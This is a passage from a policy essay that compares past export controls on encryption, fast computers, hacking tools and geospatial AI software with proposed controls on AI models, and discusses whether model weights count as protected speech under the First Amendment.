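Some of the damage came to light 15 years after the rules changed. In the 1990s, a program that used public-key cryptography to exchange keys qualified for easy export only if its public keys had 512 bits or fewer. Public keys have to be much longer than the 56-bit keys used in other kinds of encryption to give the same security, because attackers have better methods than trying every possibility. With RSA, a common public-key system, they can work out the private key by finding the two prime numbers whose product is part of the public key. In 1999 researchers needed about seven months to do this for a 512-bit number. By 2015 it took a few hours and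 about $100 of rented computing.

Programmers had given web servers an "export" setting so that the servers could communicate with browsers sold abroad, which had weak encryption. After 2000 hardly anybody needed the setting, but many servers still offered it.

Researchers announced the FREAK attack in March 2015. An attacker on a café's wireless network, for example, could intercept a browser's request for a secure connection and change it to ask for export-grade encryption. The server would then send a 512-bit key. Browsers should have rejected a key they had not asked for, but a bug made several of them, including Apple's Safari, accept it. The attacker could then work out the private key and read the traffic. Many servers used the same weak key for long periods, so one calculation could decrypt many connections. At first, more than a third of secure web servers with browser-trusted certificates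 were vulnerable, including the one for the NSA's public website.

Two months later, another team described Logjam, a similar attack on Diffie–Hellman, a method for agreeing on encryption keys. This time the weakness was in the rules for setting up secure connections, so it affected all the major browsers. After a week of calculation for one 512-bit prime number, the researchers could break individual connections that used it in about a minute. Because 82 per cent of vulnerable servers used the same prime, that calculation was enough to attack connections to about 7 per cent of the million most popular websites.

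The export rules were one of several causes of these flaws. Programmers also made mistakes, and website operators left an obsolete setting switched on for years. But without the rules, programmers would have had little reason to create the weak setting. Browser makers fixed both problems by refusing the short keys, and there is no public evidence that criminals used either attack widely.

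## Which lessons from earlier software controls apply to AI?

People usually cite encryption as the precedent in arguments about AI, but the United States has also tried to control exports of fast computers, hacking tools and one kind of AI software. Some of the problems those controls ran into are closer to the ones AI raises than encryption's problems were.

### Fast computers

During the Cold War, the United States and its allies coordinated their export controls on the Soviet bloc through a committee called COCOM. *Mind the Gap* (Khlaaf, Myers West and Whittaker, 2024) notes that American controls aimed at the Soviet Union in the 1970s covered high-performance computers. By the 1990s the rules relied on a single measure, the number of operations a computer could in theory perform each second. An exporter needed a licence for any machine above a limit that varied with the destination and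 the buyer.

The limit soon applied to ordinary computers. From 1996, sellers needed a licence to sell a computer capable of more than 2,000 million operations a second to military buyers in about 50 countries, including China, India and Russia. In 1999 Apple released a desktop computer that exceeded this limit, the Power Mac G4, and advertised it with pictures of tanks. Presidents Clinton and Bush raised the limit repeatedly, until in 2002 it reached 190,000 million, 95 times the 1996 level. On average, it doubled about every 11 months.

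Congress made it harder for the limit to keep up with faster computers. A 1997 law required the president to notify Congress and wait 180 days before raising the limit, which was more than half the time the limit took to double. Congress later shortened the wait but kept the notification requirement. That requirement is probably why the changes in one rule in the Federal Register (2017) took effect on 15 August for most entries but on 25 September for computers.

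Buyers could also get round the limit by linking many slower computers into a cluster. In December 2000 the Government Accountability Office called the system ineffective. The Commerce Department adopted a new measure of speed in 2006 and has raised the new limit several times too.

Fixed limits on computers mostly became too strict over time, because they caught more and more harmless machines. The threshold of 10^26 training operations will likewise catch more companies as computing gets cheaper, but it will have the added problem of missing a growing number of dangerous models as training methods improve. BIS has at least learned from the clusters, since its November 2026 chip rule counts linked data centres together.

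### Hacking tools

In December 2013 the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, the export-control group that also dealt with encryption, agreed to restrict tools for "intrusion software". This is software that evades a computer's defences to take data or run an outsider's commands. European companies such as Hacking Team in Italy had been selling spyware to governments that used it against dissidents. The agreement controlled the systems for creating, delivering and operating intrusion software, and the knowledge needed to develop it, but not the intrusion software itself.

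Defenders use much of the same knowledge as attackers. In May 2015 BIS published its first draft of an American rule, which would have required a licence to export to any country except Canada. Security researchers feared they would need permission to explain a flaw in a product to its foreign maker. A multinational might have needed a licence to test the security of its own offices abroad. BIS received hundreds of comments, most of them hostile, and withdrew the draft.

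The United States then went back to the Wassenaar members, who agreed in 2017 to exempt information shared to report a flaw or respond to an attack. BIS issued a new rule in October 2021, which took effect in March 2022, more than eight years after the original agreement. Companies can now send most of these tools to most countries without a licence, but they still need one for many government buyers and for countries that concern the US government.

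BIS eventually based its rule on who would receive a tool, because attackers and defenders use tools with the same abilities. Anthropic and OpenAI took much the same approach with their vetting programmes. Governments also acted against particular companies faster than they wrote general rules. Italy withdrew Hacking Team's general export licence in 2016, while the United States was still rewriting its rule. In November 2021, the United States put the Israeli spyware company NSO Group on its Entity List.

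Eight years is far too long to spend finalizing a rule on AI. But enforcing BIS's 2015 draft immediately would have hurt the people who fix software flaws. An agency that wants to restrict models based on their hacking ability would do well to show defenders its draft first, even if they have only a few weeks to review it.

### Software for reading satellite pictures

In January 2020 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) tried a much narrower definition. Its rule, *Addition of Software Specially Designed To Automate the Analysis of Geospatial Imagery*, required a licence to send certain programs to any country except Canada. ArentFox Schiff's *US Issues First Unilateral Export Control on Artificial Intelligence Software* describes it as the first export control on AI software that the United States imposed without its allies.

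The rule applied only to programs that let a user mark objects, such as vehicles or houses, in pictures of the ground, evened out the scale, colour and rotation of the marked examples, trained a neural network on them, and used that network to find the same kind of object in other pictures. A program that did only three of these things could be exported freely. The law firm Paul Hastings explains that the same was true of a program that could do all four but was developed for another purpose.

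This spared ordinary software companies, but it also made the rule easy to avoid. *Self-Destructing Models* (Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) cites a demonstration in which somebody used only open-source software to adapt CLIP, a general-purpose model published by OpenAI, to analyse satellite images. The rule did not cover CLIP because it was not "specially designed" for that job.

BIS had put the software in 0Y521, the temporary category that Mayer Brown suggests using for AI models. An entry there lasts a year. BIS can extend it twice if the government has asked other countries to adopt the same control, and after that only if a senior official decides that the national interest requires it. According to BIS's *Export Control Classification Number 0Y521 Series Supplement* (2022), the United States proposed the control to Wassenaar in time, but the members did not formally meet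 in 2020 because of the pandemic and had too little time to discuss the proposal in 2021.

The second extension ran out on 6 January 2023. Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 774* records no later one, so the control seems to have lapsed. (The table still lists the software, but it also lists an epoxy whose control was due to end in 2016.)

The category has advantages for AI, because the Defense and State departments have to agree to each entry and every developer can read the criteria. But a narrow rule would have to describe a model's purpose, and a general-purpose model has no single purpose. A broader rule is also difficult to write. Khlaaf and colleagues argue that AI systems consist of the same kinds of software and hardware as other computer systems, so restricting those parts would hinder ordinary computing. They would rather control the data that models learn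 from, especially personal data with military uses. That might help limit surveillance, but it would do little about hacking, which models learn largely from ordinary code.

### Satellite navigation

Woodward and Rogoyski take another precedent from the Global Positioning System (GPS). The United States deliberately made the civilian signal less accurate until 2000, and afterwards kept the ability to deny the service in a crisis. They argue that the mere possibility of denial drove Europe to fund Galileo, Russia to revive GLONASS and China to build BeiDou, at a combined cost of tens of billions of dollars.

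Galileo shows that even close allies will pay to duplicate a service they can use for free. Fear of a cut-off was surely not the only motive, since armed forces want their own navigation systems anyway and governments like to support their aerospace industries. But allies have more reason to duplicate AI, because the United States actually cut them off in June 2026.

Countries may find it harder to follow Galileo's example with AI, because a navigation satellite can work for more than a decade, while a frontier model falls behind within months. A European equivalent for AI would need a new model every year, so most countries have more to gain from storing another developer's open-weight model.

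### How AI models differ from encryption

The comparison with encryption comes out very differently for hosted and open-weight models.

| | Encryption in the 1990s | Hosted frontier model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost to create | One programmer could write a good program | Hundreds of millions of dollars | Often large for the developer, nothing for the user |
| Cost to copy | Almost nothing | High: a rival must steal the weights or distil some of the abilities | Almost nothing |
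| Can use stay on the provider's servers? | Rarely, since users need to keep their own keys | Yes | Only if the user chooses a hosted version |
| Need for scarce chips | None | High, but the provider supplies them | High for the largest models, low for small ones |
| Foreign supply | Hundreds of products, few of them built into popular programs | A few developers, mostly Chinese, some months behind | Strong, and led by Chinese companies |
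| Value to defenders | Protects whoever uses it | Finds flaws for defenders and attackers alike | Much the same, but weaker and with no monitoring |
| Useful life | Decades for a good cipher | Months at the frontier | Months at the frontier |

A hosted model is much easier to control than encryption software was. People who want to keep a message secret have to encrypt it on their own machines, because sending it to someone else's server first would expose it, so Philip Zimmermann could not have recalled PGP after releasing it. A hosted model runs on its provider's servers, which is how Anthropic could withdraw Fable 5 worldwide in one evening.

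Like PGP, an open-weight model cannot be recalled, but the largest models are too big to run on the home computers that could run PGP. Woodward and Rogoyski cite a July 2026 letter from the Little Tech Association, written for 179 founders and companies, which notes that people usually reach frontier-scale open models through specialised cloud companies. Those companies can check customers, keep logs and limit use, so a government has some influence over how people use a very large published model, though less over a rich attacker with its own chips.

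This influence shrinks as computing gets cheaper. *The Open-Weight Paradox* cites Stanford figures showing that the cost of running a model as good as GPT-3.5 fell more than 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024, halving about every three months. Abilities that need a data centre this year may need only an office computer in a few years.

Foreign supply is a bigger problem for AI controls than it was for encryption controls. Foreign encryption programs were poor substitutes for American browsers and office systems, but a French company can now get a complete Chinese model that does most of what an American one does. Commercial pressure to lift a restriction is therefore likely to build faster, especially for ordinary work that both models do equally well.

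Defenders' needs are a weaker argument against restricting AI models that can hack than they were against restricting encryption. Everyone needed strong encryption on their own computer to be safe, so the export rules left every foreign user of a weak browser exposed. A few organisations such as Mozilla can use a hacking model to protect millions of people by repairing widely used software, though this does not help with software that only one factory in Malaysia uses.

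The most important difference is probably how long the software stays useful. A good 128-bit cipher from the 1990s still protects messages today, so a foreigner who obtained one had little need for a newer one. Someone who copies a frontier model has to copy another a few months later to keep up. A government can therefore lose control of one model and still restrict the next. But it also has to make a new decision for every model, with the cost and delay that involves, whereas encryption rules could stay much the same for years.

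An old model can still be dangerous after a better one appears. Over time, defenders against hacking can repair the flaws that an old model could find. But a model that could guide a beginner through making a pathogen would remain just as dangerous after better models came out. The encryption precedent is a serious warning for that kind of ability, because one published copy could permanently defeat access controls.

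### What the precedent can prove

Woodward and Rogoyski say that the encryption controls failed. They take this to show that it is hard to control the export of anything people can copy for almost nothing, and they add that open-weight models raise the same problem.

That conclusion follows for published weights. But "failed" is too strong a word for a policy that, according to the National Research Council, significantly slowed the use of encryption worldwide. Woodward and Rogoyski's own reply to sceptics is that a restriction can do harm for months before it fails. That argument is stronger if the encryption controls worked for a while. Most foreigners waited roughly four years for strong encryption in their browsers, which suggests that the controls did.

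The precedent of cryptography gives less support to the prediction that migrating experts will undermine controls on AI. In the 1990s, a programmer needed little more than the knowledge in a textbook to write a working encryption program. An AI researcher who moves abroad still needs thousands of chips to train a capable model, so her departure would undermine a restriction on models only if her new employer could get those chips.

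In *The Open-Weight Paradox*, Gomes uses the same history to support a proposal for supervision built into chips. Gomes writes that export controls work reasonably well on physical goods that officials can trace, but much less well on software.

Two of the precedents count against this move to hardware. The limits on fast computers did not hold, even though the computers were physical goods. The Clipper chip built government access into hardware, and hardly anyone bought it. Gomes could fairly answer that many companies made desktop computers in the 1990s, while Nvidia designs most of the best AI chips and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes them, so buyers have fewer alternatives. He also proposes that several parties have to sign any command to slow or disable a chip, an idea he takes from the codes that protect nuclear weapons. That would address the objection abroad that Americans held Clipper's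 keys.

Gomes's proposal would still make chips harder to sell. He cites a warning that a remote off-switch could discourage even allied countries from using chips that have one, and Chinese laboratories would have another reason to buy from Huawei. He also accepts that access limits and export controls can reduce real risks, particularly from extreme capabilities. His conclusion is therefore narrower than his comparison of weights with encryption suggests, and it gives little reason to doubt that a company can keep a hosted model to itself.

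### Are weights protected speech?

Cryptographers challenged the export rules as restrictions on speech, and an AI developer could try the same argument. In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) examine how the US First Amendment's protection of free speech might apply to training algorithms, weights and outputs. Both want the government to restrict dangerous models, so they have an interest in concluding that the First Amendment allows it.

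They think courts would probably protect training algorithms, because people write these in programming languages that others can read, and engineers discuss them much as cryptographers discussed Daniel Bernstein's program. The case is strongest for university research. To stop publication of a training method, the government might have to meet the standard from the 1971 Pentagon Papers case and show that publication would cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage.

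The government has rarely won on that ground. In 1979 a judge did stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped the case after a newspaper published similar material, so no higher court ruled on it.

Mark and Scher expect less protection for weights. They argue that nobody discusses a model's trillions of numbers one by one, and that the numbers serve as instructions to a machine but convey nothing to a person. They liken weights to object code and say that the appeal court in *Bernstein* refused to protect it, but the court left that question open, in an opinion it later withdrew. A developer could also reply that scientists share results by publishing weights for others to study.

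Whether model weights count as speech may matter less than it seems, because courts have often upheld restrictions on code without denying that it can be speech. In 2001 an appeal court accepted that a program for unlocking DVDs was partly expressive but still upheld an order banning a website from posting it, because the order targeted what the program did. Mark and Scher list similar results for software that simulates nuclear reactors and for code that helps people make untraceable guns. A government that could show real harm from a set of weights would have a good chance of restricting them even if they were speech.

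Mark and Scher think the First Amendment rights at stake in a model's outputs belong to the people who use the model. Somebody who writes a pamphlet with Claude is still speaking, just as she would be with a typewriter, even if the result differs somewhat from what she intended. Americans also have a right to receive information, including foreign propaganda. The German student in Ohio could probably rely on these rights, but the Malaysian engineer could not, because the First Amendment does not protect foreigners abroad. An American company might still claim its own right to send her an answer.

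### What a licensing law would need

If courts treated models or their outputs as speech, a law that required permission before release would be a "prior restraint", a restriction imposed before anyone speaks. The Supreme Court has allowed some prior restraints, in cases about film censors and permits for marches, but only with safeguards. According to Mark and Scher, the law must set clear standards for granting or refusing permission, require a prompt decision, let applicants go to court, and make the government prove that a refusal is justified.

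Lutnick's June 2026 order would do badly on this test because it set no standard or deadline for granting a licence and offered little prospect of judicial review. The FRONTIER Act would do better because it provides for written findings, time limits and review. Mark and Scher also expect courts to require a new law from Congress before an agency takes on a power this large.

A court would then ask whether the law depends on the content of the speech. If it does, the government must show a compelling interest and restrict no more speech than necessary. If it doesn't, the government needs only an important interest and a law reasonably closely connected to it. A rule that blocks models for giving instructions on making a virus depends on the content of their answers, so it might face the stricter test.

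Mark and Scher think that a restriction on distributing a model could survive a court challenge. In 2010 the Supreme Court let the government stop an American group from teaching peaceful conflict resolution to two organisations it had designated as terrorist, without proof that either was planning an attack on the United States. But the students in that case belonged to named terrorist groups, while most people who download a model are harmless. A court might reasonably ask for better evidence before letting the government keep a model from all of them.

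This gives the threshold of 10^26 operations an unexpected advantage. It is a poor measure of danger, but it does not depend on the content of a model's output, so a law based on it would probably face a less strict legal standard. A law based on the NSA's tests of hacking ability would target the harm much more closely but might be harder to defend in court.
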